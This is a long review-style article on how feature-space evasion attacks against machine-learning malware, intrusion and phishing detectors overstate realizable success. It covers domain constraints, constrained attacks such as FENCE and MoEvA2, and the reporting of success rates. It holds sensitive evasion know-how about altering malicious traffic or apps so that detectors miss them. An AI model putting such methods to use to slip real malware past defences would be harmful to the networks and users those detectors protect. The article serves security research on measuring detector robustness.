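# How much feature-space evasion results overstate realizable attack success

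## What does a feature-space evasion rate measure, and what does it leave out?

Much security software now uses machine learning to decide whether a file, network connection or web page is malicious. Older detectors compare a file with signatures of known malware, so they recognise only what someone has already collected. A learned detector trains on many labelled examples, both malicious and harmless. Ling, Wu and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) that this approach is attractive because it may also catch malware nobody has seen before. In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious object so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless.

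The model inside such a detector scores a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the object by a procedure called the feature mapping. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues write the mapping as φ(z) = x, where z is an object from the problem space (the set of real files, apps, traffic or pages) and x is a point in the feature space (the set of vectors).

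Drebin, a much-studied Android malware detector, represents an app as a vector with one entry for each possible component, such as a permission request or system call. The entry is 1 if the app contains that component and 0 if it does not. *DeepTrust* (2025) reports that the full vector has up to 1,461,078 entries. A network intrusion detector may use far fewer features. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) includes a dataset that describes each connection with ten numbers, including the ports, the bytes and packets in each direction, and the duration. The paper's phishing detector uses 48 properties of a web address and its page, such as the length of the address.

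For software, the mapping from apps to feature vectors can't be inverted, because two different apps can share a vector and many vectors correspond to no app.

### Three kinds of attack

A feature-space attack changes a sample's feature vector x directly, without modifying the object it represents. In the formulation of Pierazzi and colleagues, reduced here to two classes, let f(x) be the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "harmless". The attack searches for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) as low as possible, and it succeeds if the value drops below zero. The evasion rate is the share of initially detected malicious samples for which the attack succeeds. Researchers usually cap the size of δ, a practice taken from image recognition. There, a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same, but a small change to a byte count does not guarantee that the object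 is essentially unchanged.

A feature-space evasion rate measures how often allowed changes can turn a malicious vector into one the model classifies as harmless. It also depends on how well the attack searches for those changes. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked one phishing classifier, a tree-based model called XGBoost, with two methods on the same data. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the range of allowed changes, was 0.980 under one method and 0.362 under the other. The weaker method estimates slopes, but a tree-based model's output is flat almost everywhere.

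A constrained feature-space attack also edits the vector, but it accepts only vectors that satisfy stated domain constraints, which are rules that every real object's features obey. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) sorts these rules by type. Some features must not change. Others must keep a legal type and range, so a yes-or-no entry must stay 0 or 1. Some features depend on one another, as a total depends on its parts. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) gives simple examples from network traffic. A connection has exactly one protocol, so one of the entries for TCP, UDP and ICMP must be 1 and the others 0. If the protocol is TCP, the service must run over TCP.

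A problem-space attack changes the real object and lets the detector extract the features as usual. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs one to state four constraints:

- Available transformations: which changes the attacker can actually make, for instance adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do afterwards, which for malware means carrying out its malicious function.
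- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive the routine clean-up a defender might run first, such as stripping out dead code.

No rule about feature vectors can fully enforce these constraints. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker may need to keep an app about as large as ordinary apps, but no feature-space rule can enforce this if no feature records size. An attack can therefore satisfy every domain constraint a researcher lists and still not be realizable, that is, achievable by a working malicious object. Building the object also changes features the attacker did not intend to change (side-effect features). The same paper proves that, if the constraints are correct, a real evasion can exist only where a constrained feature-space evasion does.

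### Four numbers that pass for realistic success

Studies that try to improve on the plain feature-space rate as a measure report several different quantities, often calling each one the "success rate". An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious samples, and a feature-space attack finds evading vectors for 900 of them. The headline rate is 90%. Researchers then discard the vectors that violate the domain constraints, which leaves 180 and gives a filtered rate of 18%. Next they rerun the whole attack, this time searching only among valid vectors, and find evasions for 650 samples, a constrained rate of 65%. When they try to turn those 650 vectors into real objects, they build 600, of which 540 both work and evade. That gives an end-to-end rate of 54% of all 1,000 samples and a built-only rate of 90% of the 600 objects.

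| Measure (invented figures) | Count | Rate | Shortfall from the headline 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 180 of 1,000 | 18% | 72 points |
| Constrained | 650 of 1,000 | 65% | 25 points |
| End-to-end | 540 of 1,000 | 54% | 36 points |
| Built-only | 540 of 600 | 90% | none |

For the same detector and the same samples, an author could report that the feature-space attack overstated real success by a factor of five, by two thirds, or not at all, and the arithmetic would be correct each time. Another reported figure is the validity rate, which is the share of adversarial vectors that satisfy the constraints. Among the 900 evading vectors it is 20%. The statement "80% of adversarial examples are invalid" therefore describes one search procedure, though it is easily misread as a finding about attackers.

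The filtered rate is the harshest of these measures and the least fair to the attacker, because the search was never given the rules used to filter its results. An attacker who knew the rules would have searched elsewhere. The 180 surviving vectors already solve the constrained problem, so a perfect search under the same constraints and cap would achieve at least 18%, and possibly much more. Grini and colleagues use this kind of filtering. They run seven standard attacks on a neural network that classifies network connections, then keep only the vectors that pass their protocol and service checks.

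The usefulness of the constrained rate depends on which constraints it includes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets an attack on an intrusion detector change only 42 features that an attacker controls, such as the sizes and timing of outgoing packets. At the smallest budget, a typical feature can grow by a factor of about 1.18. Budgets up to 0.2 at most roughly double it, and the study treats the largest, 0.5, as a stress test rather than a realistic attacker. These limits are well considered, but they do not by themselves make a flow's duration, sizes and rates consistent with one another.

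*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each malicious flow towards the average harmless flow, then adjusts the result to fit its domain constraints. According to the paper, these constraints "do not guarantee" that an attacker could produce the flow and exclude only trivially infeasible ones. The paper also notes that every malicious flow ends up at the same point at the maximum setting, so a test on 15,000 flows records a single model decision 15,000 times.

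For the end-to-end and built-only rates there is a real case where the difference matters. Pierazzi and colleagues built modified Android malware and tested it against Drebin and against Sec-SVM, a variant designed to force an attacker to change more features. They report that 100% of the successfully generated apps evaded, in all four settings they tried. An appendix gives the share of attempts in which their program-analysis tool, FlowDroid, ran without errors. If every failed attempt counts as a failed evasion, the end-to-end rates are these:

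| Detector | Attack that just crosses the threshold | Attack that aims well past it |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The paper attributes the failures to bugs in a research prototype and argues that they set no theoretical limit on the attack. That seems right if the question is whether Drebin can be evaded, since a determined attacker would fix the bugs. But failures become more common as the attack has to make more changes, so the built-only rate of 100% hides a difference between the two detectors. Their end-to-end rates differ by about 9 points for the first attack and about 12 for the second. Part of the defence's effect may be that more of the attacker's apps fail to build.

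Here, "works" means that the attack preserves the malicious behaviour by construction and that the team installed and started each modified app on an emulator, which they call a smoke test. That test would catch a badly broken app but would not exercise every path through the code.

The choice of starting samples can distort any of these measures. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM only 4,108, and the team attacked only the detected ones. If they had included the apps that Sec-SVM missed, 31% of the malware would have counted as evading it without any modification. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about robust accuracy, the share of attacked samples that the model still classifies correctly. It equals one minus the attack success rate only if the attack starts from samples the model classified correctly.

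### What recent studies do

Attacks carried out only in feature space remain common. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) state that they study feature-space attacks exclusively, citing controlled evaluation and practical relevance. They attack eight Android malware detectors that take 10,000-entry Drebin vectors as input. When the attacker has full knowledge of each defence and can make unlimited changes, success rates range from 94.56% to 100%. Against the undefended network, the median successful attack flips four entries.

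Their attack keeps entries at 0 or 1 and within set bounds. To get from a vector to an app, the paper assumes an approximate inverse of the feature mapping, but it reports no apps built with one. The rounding procedure can switch an entry off as well as on. In a real app, switching one off could remove something the malware needs, depending on the bounds set for each feature.

The study is still useful because it shows that PAD-SMA, the strongest of the eight defences, is weaker than earlier tests suggested. Those tests credited it with more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 attacks, but a better search reduced that to about 5%. The 94.56% evasion rate does not measure the share of real malware that would get through.

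Rajhans and Khawarev test five attacks on four datasets covering phishing and intrusion detection. They describe the attacks as unconstrained except for a cap that lets each feature move by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation. Their main metric, the Robustness Index, averages accuracy over the range of caps and over both harmless and malicious samples, so subtracting it from 1 does not give an evasion rate.

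They acknowledge that unconstrained changes to network traffic features can yield records that "no real flow could generate", because some features are functions of others, but they leave constraints to future work. They are less concerned about realism for phishing, because the attacker writes the page and controls most of its features.

An attacker who controls a feature still cannot set it to an arbitrary value, which weakens that defence of the phishing results. The paper describes the 48 phishing features as binary or ternary. The two values of a binary feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 variable is never more than one half. Neighbouring values of an evenly spaced three-valued feature are at least one standard deviation apart. A move of 0.3 standard deviations therefore cannot reach another valid value, so where the paper's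 description holds, every change the attack makes to such a feature produces a number that no page has.

The paper also calls its robustness values "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty", but they seem to be lower bounds. Removing constraints makes the attacker's task easier, so if the search is good, a realistic attacker should find the detector harder to beat than these values suggest.

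*CaFA* (2025), which proposes a constrained attack for tabular data, gives a practical reason why researchers still use feature-space attacks. These attacks work on any table of numbers, whereas no known technique produces problem-space attacks generically, so researchers keep inventing new ones for domains such as phishing pages, PDF files and programs. The paper adds that feature-space attacks are often unrealizable.

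These examples don't show how common the practice is. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that propose attacks on tabular models, 19 of them on cybersecurity, and found that 23 of the 53 made feasibility a focus in their title or abstract. Their review leaves out attacks that operate before feature extraction, so it is little help in estimating how much problem-space work exists. In intrusion detection, *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no earlier attack that applied one fixed change to every sample while respecting the exact mathematical relations between features. In Android research, at least one benchmark, ELSA-RAMD, scores detectors on altered feature vectors and altered apps in separate tracks, according to *DeepTrust*.

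A published feature-space evasion rate counts the evasions that a particular search found under a particular list of rules. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial networks, gives the usual view among researchers who distinguish feature-space from realizable success, which is that feature-space rates "systematically overestimate realisable ones" and that the formal work of Pierazzi and colleagues explains why. That work does explain why a gap can arise, but its proof concerns whether an evasion exists, so the size of the gap, and even its direction in a given study, has to be measured.

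## How many feature-space adversarial examples could not exist?

Standard attacks from image recognition, run on security data without domain constraints, mostly produce feature vectors that no real object could have. In several published tests, every vector was invalid. The share of invalid vectors depends almost as much on which rules the researchers checked as on which attack they ran.

Capping the size of the changes doesn't prevent impossible examples, because a connection that is 5% UDP is as impossible as one that is half UDP. Some recent work still relies on a cap. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses two standard attacks, limits how far each feature can move, and justifies the limit as "maintaining the semantic validity of network traffic".

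### How a vector breaks the rules

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, examined the output of standard attacks on an intrusion detector and found a large proportion of invalid examples. Their data came from NSL-KDD, a widely used benchmark of labelled network connections that goes back to 1999. They describe four faults:

- Values outside the legal range. One feature records what proportion of recent connections went to the same service. It cannot exceed 1, but an attack pushed it to 2.31.
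- Fractions in yes-or-no fields. The field that records whether a user logged in held 0.72 in one example.
- Several categories at once. Some examples partly switched on both IRC and Telnet as the service of a single connection.
- Broken links between features. Some error rates in the data normally rise and fall together, and an attack that changes them separately can produce a combination that makes no sense.

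They counted the first three faults but not the broken links, because the dataset comes with no explicit rules for them.

Other researchers have written down some of these links. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that, in botnet data, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. In a Windows program, the number of system functions marked as imported cannot exceed the recorded total of imports. Among network services, SSH runs over TCP, the time service NTP runs over UDP, and DNS can use either. A phishing page's address cannot contain more digits than characters.

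How an attack spreads its changes across features largely determines how often it breaks such rules. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount, in the direction that raises the model's error. Merzouk's team set that amount at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left fractions in the yes-or-no fields and made every FGSM example invalid. Every example was also invalid for the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps, and for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary and alters nearly every feature. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the most influential features, about two per connection in this test, but 67.29% of its examples still had a fraction in a yes-or-no field.

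No FGSM example passed the checks, while up to about a third of the JSMA examples may have. The detection rate doesn't show this difference, since both attacks cut it from 75.11% to 24.88%.

These figures describe raw attack output because the team ran the attacks without clipping, a routine step that keeps values inside their legal range. Some of the faults were therefore easy to avoid. Rounding would repair the yes-or-no fields by turning 0.1 back into 0, but it would also undo the attack's change to those fields. The team did not measure how many examples would still evade after rounding.

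### A count that rounds first

Grini and colleagues do round the yes-or-no fields before they check anything. They also use NSL-KDD, and they attack only its malicious connections. Their first target is a neural network with three hidden layers. Besides FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA, they run three more attacks:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps and pulls the result back inside the cap.
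- Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a very small change that still fools the model.
- Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates slopes from the model's outputs.

After rounding, the study discards vectors whose protocol, service and connection flag are incompatible. The share of invalid examples reached 80.3% for the worst attack and was lowest for Carlini and Wagner's. The study considers JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks because it changes few features, and considers PGD, FGSM and BIM poorly suited to network data.

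The study then reports that filtering cut "severity" by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. Grini and colleagues never define severity. From the way they use it, it seems to be the percentage of attacked malicious connections that a classifier misses. They also took examples made against the first network and tried them on seven other classifiers, with results such as these:

| Classifier | Attack | Severity before filtering | Severity after filtering |
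|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Random forest | DeepFool | 48.45 | 4.27 |
| Random forest | Carlini and Wagner | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| Convolutional network | BIM | 54.69 | 0.16 |
| k-nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |

The increase for k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that compares each connection with similar known ones, is odd. Filtering only removes examples, so it could not have raised the rate if the team had kept dividing by the number of attacked connections. The most likely explanation is that they divided by the number of surviving examples, although rounding may also have pushed some connections across the classifier's decision boundary. The denominator affects how to read the low figures. If the team divided by survivors, 0.16 means that the classifier caught nearly all the valid examples, but if they divided by all attacked connections,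 it could mean only that few examples were valid.

After filtering, JSMA, DeepFool, PGD and BIM all have a rate of exactly 4.27 against the random forest. Four different attacks would rarely produce the same rate by chance. The remaining evasions may be mostly malicious traffic that the random forest already missed before any attack. The miss rate on unaltered traffic would help settle this, but the team does not report it.

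Grini and colleagues' filter has gaps. They criticise earlier work for neglecting numerical features such as duration, packet counts and byte counts, but their printed procedure checks only the protocol, service, flag and yes-or-no fields. A vector with an impossible byte total would pass, so the true invalid share could be higher than they report.

Other details could shift the count in the opposite direction. The text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the printed procedure converts values to integers, which in many programming languages drops the decimals. If the code did that, a TCP entry lowered from 1 to 0.9 would become 0, and the filter would reject a connection that rounding would have kept. The printed procedure also has no branch that keeps UDP or ICMP traffic, but its title limits it to the TCP case, so the team probably had matching code for the other protocols.

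When the team generated examples against a convolutional network instead, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid ones. None of these attacks used the rules to guide its search, so we can't tell from this result whether valid evasions of the network exist. The team takes the result as a sign that complex models are more robust, but it may only mean that these attacks moved in directions that break the rules when used against this network.

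The paper concludes that restricting examples to valid ranges "often amplifies their impact on model vulnerability". But in its table of seven classifiers and six attacks, severity falls in 41 of the 42 comparisons and rises only for k-nearest neighbours under JSMA. The finding that many examples fail even basic protocol checks seems reliable and agrees with Merzouk's results. The severity figures deserve much less weight.

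### When the attack knows the rules

Before their experiments on retraining detectors, Dyrmishi and colleagues checked attacks with and without built-in constraints against the same lists of rules.

| Data | Attack | How it treats the constraints | Valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | PGD | Ignores them | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Builds them in | 100% |
| Windows malware | PGD | Ignores them | 0% |
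| Windows malware | MoEvA2, constraints removed | Ignores them | 2% |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | Searches for vectors that satisfy them | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | Changes the actual file | 100% |

PGD can have a rate of 0% even when its vectors are close to describing real objects. Suppose a botnet record shows 10 connections of 500 bytes each, for a total of 5,000 bytes. An attack that edits each number separately might produce 11 connections of 480 bytes each and a total of 5,200 bytes. The total should be 5,280, so the vector is invalid. Anyone who knew the rule could correct the total and test the record again, but an attack that changes all three numbers independently will almost never satisfy the equation.

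The 100% rates are less informative than they look. FENCE satisfies its constraints by construction, and MoEvA2 includes them in its objective, so both are almost certain to score high on similar rules. AIMED produces working Windows files, so its score checks whether the rules wrongly reject such files. This check is weak, because the team derived some of its malware constraints partly from files that AIMED had made.

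Dyrmishi and colleagues class MoEvA2 as unrealistic despite its perfect score, because they see no guarantee that its vectors can be turned back into files. They accept FENCE as realistic because its design is supposed to make every vector translatable into traffic, but in this experiment they checked only the vectors.

A simpler way to avoid breaking protocol rules is to hold the relevant features fixed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does this for the server's replies, the TCP flags, the protocol fields and the initial window sizes. An attack under those limits cannot turn a TCP connection into a partly UDP one, so filtering for such faults would remove nothing.

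### Rules learned from data

Writing constraints by hand takes expertise, and the documentation of a dataset often omits them. Some researchers therefore learn the rules from genuine samples.

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) start from a few features, such as the protocol, that limit the values other features can take. They allow a pair of values if at least one training example contains it. This rule is easy to apply, but they acknowledge that it can forbid combinations that the protocol permits but the dataset lacks.

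A year later the group used a more general method in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021). It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that any genuine sample breaks. For two yes-or-no features, for example, it starts with four rules, each forbidding one combination. If both features are on in some genuine samples and both are off in the rest, the method deletes the rules against those two combinations and keeps the rules against the two mixed ones.

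The team chose the most permissive version because they wanted to study the attacker whom the constraints hinder least. In that version, a rule specifies one value for every feature and rejects only vectors that differ from it on all of them. A vector with an impossible pair of values can therefore pass if it matches the rule on another feature.

They learned 5,330 rules from NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, and 1,995 from a phishing dataset reduced to 10. When they ran PGD in small steps, at least 60% of its examples broke the rules on each dataset beyond ten steps, with a high of 82%. Their own attack changes only the most influential feature at each step, and after ten steps no more than about 10% of its examples broke the rules.

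Genuine data can also violate learned rules. In the test sets, 1.7% of NSL-KDD samples and 0.45% of phishing samples violated rules learned from the training data alone. Those rates are far below 60% or 82%, so mistaken rules cannot explain much of PGD's failure.

Still, a learned rule may describe a pattern in the dataset that real traffic doesn't have to follow. Some rules learned from NSL-KDD match known facts about TCP, such as that a rejected connection carries no data. Another rule was that connections with certain handshake errors went to many different destinations. Almost all of those connections came from attackers probing a network, and a different attacker could break the pattern without violating any protocol.

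### How strict should the rules be?

A useful set of rules must accept genuine samples and reject impossible ones. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues measured both. To measure rejection, they altered genuine records so that each broke a hand-written rule, then counted how many of the altered records the learned rules caught. The main test used bank-marketing data, for which four suitable hand-written rules already existed. It compared "denial constraints", which list conditions that cannot all be true, with the method that Sheatsley's group used.

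| Learned rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Deliberate violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley group's method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The 51,000 permissive rules missed more than nine in ten violations, and a hundred denial constraints did about as well. The largest set caught every violation but also rejected 85.6% of the genuine records, so its rejection of a record would be very weak evidence that the record is invalid.

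The test in *CaFA* breaks one rule at a time, whereas PGD changes many features together and is more likely to violate even a permissive rule. An attack that changes one or two features can more easily stay below the threshold. Sheatsley's figure of 10% for the sparse attack may therefore understate its violations more than the figures of 60% to 82% understate PGD's. The bank data cannot prove this for network traffic, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the other 90% of the sparse attack's examples as realizable.

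Stricter rules also lower the measured success of an attack. On the bank data, the attack in *CaFA* succeeded on about 78% of records under weak rules and about 30% under strong ones. Part of that drop comes from catching impossible records that the weak rules allowed, but part must come from ruling out records that could exist, since the strong rules rejected more than a tenth of the genuine data.

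Hand-written rules have their own problems. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five for phishing pages. One requires that the share of a page's links that are empty or lead back to the page, plus the share that lead to other sites, add up to at most 100%. Only 99.9% of the dataset satisfies this seemingly indisputable rule, so either the rule or a few of the recorded values must be slightly off.

A hand-written list can also be very short. The phishing-address data in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) has 14 linear constraints for 63 features. Fourteen well-chosen equations may exclude more examples than thousands of permissive learned rules would. Still, two studies that both report "valid" examples may define the word quite differently.

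### What a filter can show

The filtered rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker who knew the rules could achieve, since that attacker could use the surviving vectors too. The bound can be very loose. Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a phishing detector under rules learned with the method that Sheatsley's group used. These are the shares of test samples that both satisfied the rules and fooled the detector:

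| Attack | Without access to the learned rules | With access |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned by the team | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| *CaFA* | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Valid evasions existed for at least 87.6% of the samples, about 27 times as many as the 3.3% left after filtering PGD's output. Filtered PGD results alone would therefore overstate how much the constraints limit evasion. Access to the rules explains only part of the difference. Even without them, the attack in *CaFA* reached 77.7%, because it keeps whole-number and categorical features valid and scales each step to the feature's range.

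Scoring conventions can hide how many adversarial examples are invalid. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts an invalid example as correctly classified. This is defensible because an object that cannot exist will never reach the detector, but it also means that an attack that produces many invalid examples makes the detector look robust.

Sheatsley and colleagues score examples the same way after trying to repair them. They report that repairing PGD's phishing examples restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy, and conclude that constraints add robustness. But their repair procedure could alter at most a fifth of the features, and it failed on about 40% of those examples. Each failure counted in the detector's favour, so some of the recovered accuracy may reflect the limits of the repair rather than any difficulty in finding valid evasions.

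The lower bound also holds only for the rules on the list. If the list omits a real constraint, some of the surviving vectors may be impossible, and an attacker working with real files or traffic could succeed less often than the filtered rate suggests. A mistaken rule causes the opposite error by discarding vectors that a real object could have. A low filtered rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe. In the group's own 2020 paper, an attack that obeyed the rules Sheatsley and colleagues had inferred from the intrusion data still fooled the models more than 95% of the time.

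## How much success survives when the attack is designed to obey the constraints?

Attacks designed to obey the constraints often keep nearly all of their success. Several constrained attacks on neural networks that detect botnets or intrusions have succeeded at least 99% of the time, so an unconstrained rate could overstate their success by at most one percentage point. Success is far lower against some other detectors, but the constraints explain only part of this, because the same search also does poorly when invalid vectors count as successes.

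### How a search stays among valid vectors

Let f(x) again be the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "harmless", and let V be the set of vectors that satisfy the domain constraints. A constrained attack looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise f(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ V

Here ε caps the size of the change. Without the condition x + δ ∈ V, this is the ordinary feature-space problem. The condition is hard to satisfy because V can be very thin. For example, when one feature must equal the product of two others, almost any small change to a valid vector makes it invalid.

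In the botnet example from the previous section, a record of 10 connections of 500 bytes became 11 connections of 480 bytes, but the total was 5,200 bytes instead of 5,280.

An attacker could run an ordinary attack and then project the result, which means moving it to a nearby vector in V. In the example here, changing the total to 5,280 would be enough. But projection ignores the detector, so it can undo the evasion. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested this on botnet traffic in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, using a mathematical solver to look for valid vectors close to PGD's output. PGD alone fooled the neural network every time but never produced a valid vector. After the solver's repairs, every vector was valid, but the network detected all of them.

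Projection has a better chance inside the search, after each step, because later steps can make up for what the correction cost. FENCE, the attack that Chernikova and Oprea (2019) present in *FENCE*, does this for simple limits such as a feature's legal range. With linked features it goes further and never lets them disagree. It sorts them into families, for instance all the features that describe traffic on one port, and gives each family a representative, such as the number of packets sent. Each round has these steps:

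1. Compute how strongly each changeable feature affects the malicious score, and pick the most influential one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, move the family's representative in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Recalculate the rest of the family so that every rule still holds.
4. If the vector is now too far from the original, halve the step until it fits under the cap.
5. Stop if the detector's answer is "harmless", and otherwise start again.

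Suppose the attacker adds two 800-byte connections to the record above. The count rises to 12 and the total to 6,600 bytes, so the average must be 550 bytes, the largest connection 800 and the smallest still 500. The attacker chose only the number and size of the added connections, and those choices determined every other change in the record.

MoEvA2, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced, is more relaxed. It may pass through invalid vectors on the way, but it pays a penalty for them. Each rule becomes a number that is zero when the vector obeys the rule. For a rule a = b the penalty is |a − b|, and for a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b). The faulty botnet record would have a penalty of |5,200 − 5,280| = 80, before any rescaling of the features. For every candidate vector x′, MoEvA2 tries to minimise three quantities at once:

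- g₁(x′), the probability of "malicious" according to the detector
- g₂(x′), the distance from the original vector
- g₃(x′), the sum of all the penalties

A candidate succeeds only if g₁ is below the detector's threshold, g₂ is within the cap and g₃ is exactly zero. The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts from copies of the original vector, which is valid, mixes and mutates them, and keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs among the three values. It uses only the detector's scores, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

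### One attack, three botnet detectors

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on CTU-13, a public dataset of traffic from a Czech university network that includes botnet infections. Their features summarise each minute of traffic by port. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, but only by sending more traffic, so the botnet's original connections stay unchanged.

FENCE attacked a neural network that had been trained on two recordings of the Neris botnet and caught 397 of 407 malicious records in a third. With distance in feature space capped at 16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The result depends heavily on that cap. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious record above a random harmless one, was 0.98 before the attack and still 0.93 with a cap of 8, but it fell to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. Testing only caps up to 8 would have made the detector look fairly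 robust. Even the larger caps are modest in practice, since every successful attack above a distance of 10 needed at most 12 extra connections.

In these traffic experiments the paper compares FENCE only with two random searches, so there is no unconstrained success rate to compare with the 99%. In one comparison, a second, weaker network took single connections as input, and the attacker could change only three features of each. FENCE always succeeded within a distance of 2, but a baseline that changed random features by random amounts also succeeded 73% of the time. The constraints could add little protection to a detector that random changes evade so often.

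Dyrmishi and colleagues later ran FENCE, with a cap of 12, against networks for three botnets. None of these networks had any adversarial training.

| Botnet | AUC on unaltered traffic (%) | Robust accuracy under FENCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| Rbot | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Virut | 79.96 | 70.84 |

The attack and its constraints were the same in each case, so the constraints alone can't explain why the attack always worked on Neris and mostly failed on Rbot and Virut. A detector that resists attack would not usually have an AUC as low as the Rbot network's, which was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A useless detector that flags nearly everything would also have a robust accuracy close to 100%, so robust accuracy alone cannot establish real resistance. The Rbot and Virut figures are therefore poor evidence that constraints protect a useful detector.

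On Neris, the constraints forced the attacker to change records more but did not lower the success rate. PGD, which ignored the constraints and stopped as soon as it evaded, moved Neris records an average of 0.12 of the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless record, while FENCE moved them 0.49 of that distance. The figures for Virut were similar, at 0.13 and 0.54, but those for Rbot were closer together, at 0.06 and 0.09. An attack that has to move records four times as far can still succeed every time if the cap on distance allows it, but under a tight cap the same constraints would greatly reduce its success.

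### Four changed features out of 123

The 2020 study by Sheatsley and colleagues is the best-known case of constraints making little difference. Its attack had a success rate above 95% on intrusion data. The team adapted JSMA so that it could raise or lower each feature and resolve conflicts as it ran. If the attack changes a connection's service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets the features that don't belong to TCP to zero.

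In one run on NSL-KDD, the constrained attack targeted 3,884 malicious connections that the model had detected. It succeeded on 99% or 100% of them in each of the four attack categories and changed an average of about four of the 123 encoded features. The paper compares this result with similar attacks on images, not with an unconstrained attack on the same connections. The missing comparison hardly affects the estimate of overstatement, because an unconstrained attack could have raised the success rate by at most about one percentage point.

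The model was not strong, though. It missed 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious connections in that run (39%) before anyone altered them. Models with an overall accuracy of about 77% were normal for this dataset at the time.

The changes the attack made are a bigger worry. Nearly all of its examples set the service to IRC and raised a count of file accesses. Both values are strongly associated with harmless traffic in the training data, so the model had learned to use them as evidence that a record is harmless. The resulting records are valid under the rules, but if an attack on a web server is changed into an IRC connection, it no longer reaches the web server.

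Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, distinguish between whether a flow is valid and whether it still works as an attack. A flow is invalid if its shortest gap between packets is longer than its longest gap. Lengthening the shortest gap while keeping it below the longest gives a valid flow, but if the attack was meant to overload a server with rapid requests, the flow may now be too slow to do so. Classifying it as harmless would then be correct. To prevent this, they add limits for each type of attack, such as never letting the shortest gap exceed the highest value on record for that type.

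Sheatsley and colleagues avoided deciding which features each attack needs by freezing random sets of features, in 55,723 combinations, and letting the attack change only the rest. They started from 317 connections that the model classified correctly with high confidence. Success began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was still slightly below 50% with five.

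That rate is surprisingly high for so little control, but the features an attack needs are not a random selection. If the model relies on those same features, freezing them would lower the attack's success rate much more than freezing a random set. An attacker who can change the features the model relies on most may need no more than five. In some of the team's tests, applying the same change to three features of every connection fooled a model on more than 80% of the connections.

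### The same rules can give 0% or 100%

The success rate of a constrained attack also depends on how well the attack searches. Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks on loan applications and three security tasks. The table gives the results for the security tasks. The unconstrained attack is PGD for the neural network and, for the other models, an older attack adapted to random forests.

| Target | Unconstrained attack: fooled the model (%) | Unconstrained attack: fooled it with a valid vector (%) | MoEvA2: fooled the model (%) | MoEvA2: fooled it with a valid vector (%) |
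|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, neural network | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, random forest | 13.02 | 0 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Windows malware, random forest | 51.99 | 0 | 100 | 39.30 |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 11.25 | 8.50 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

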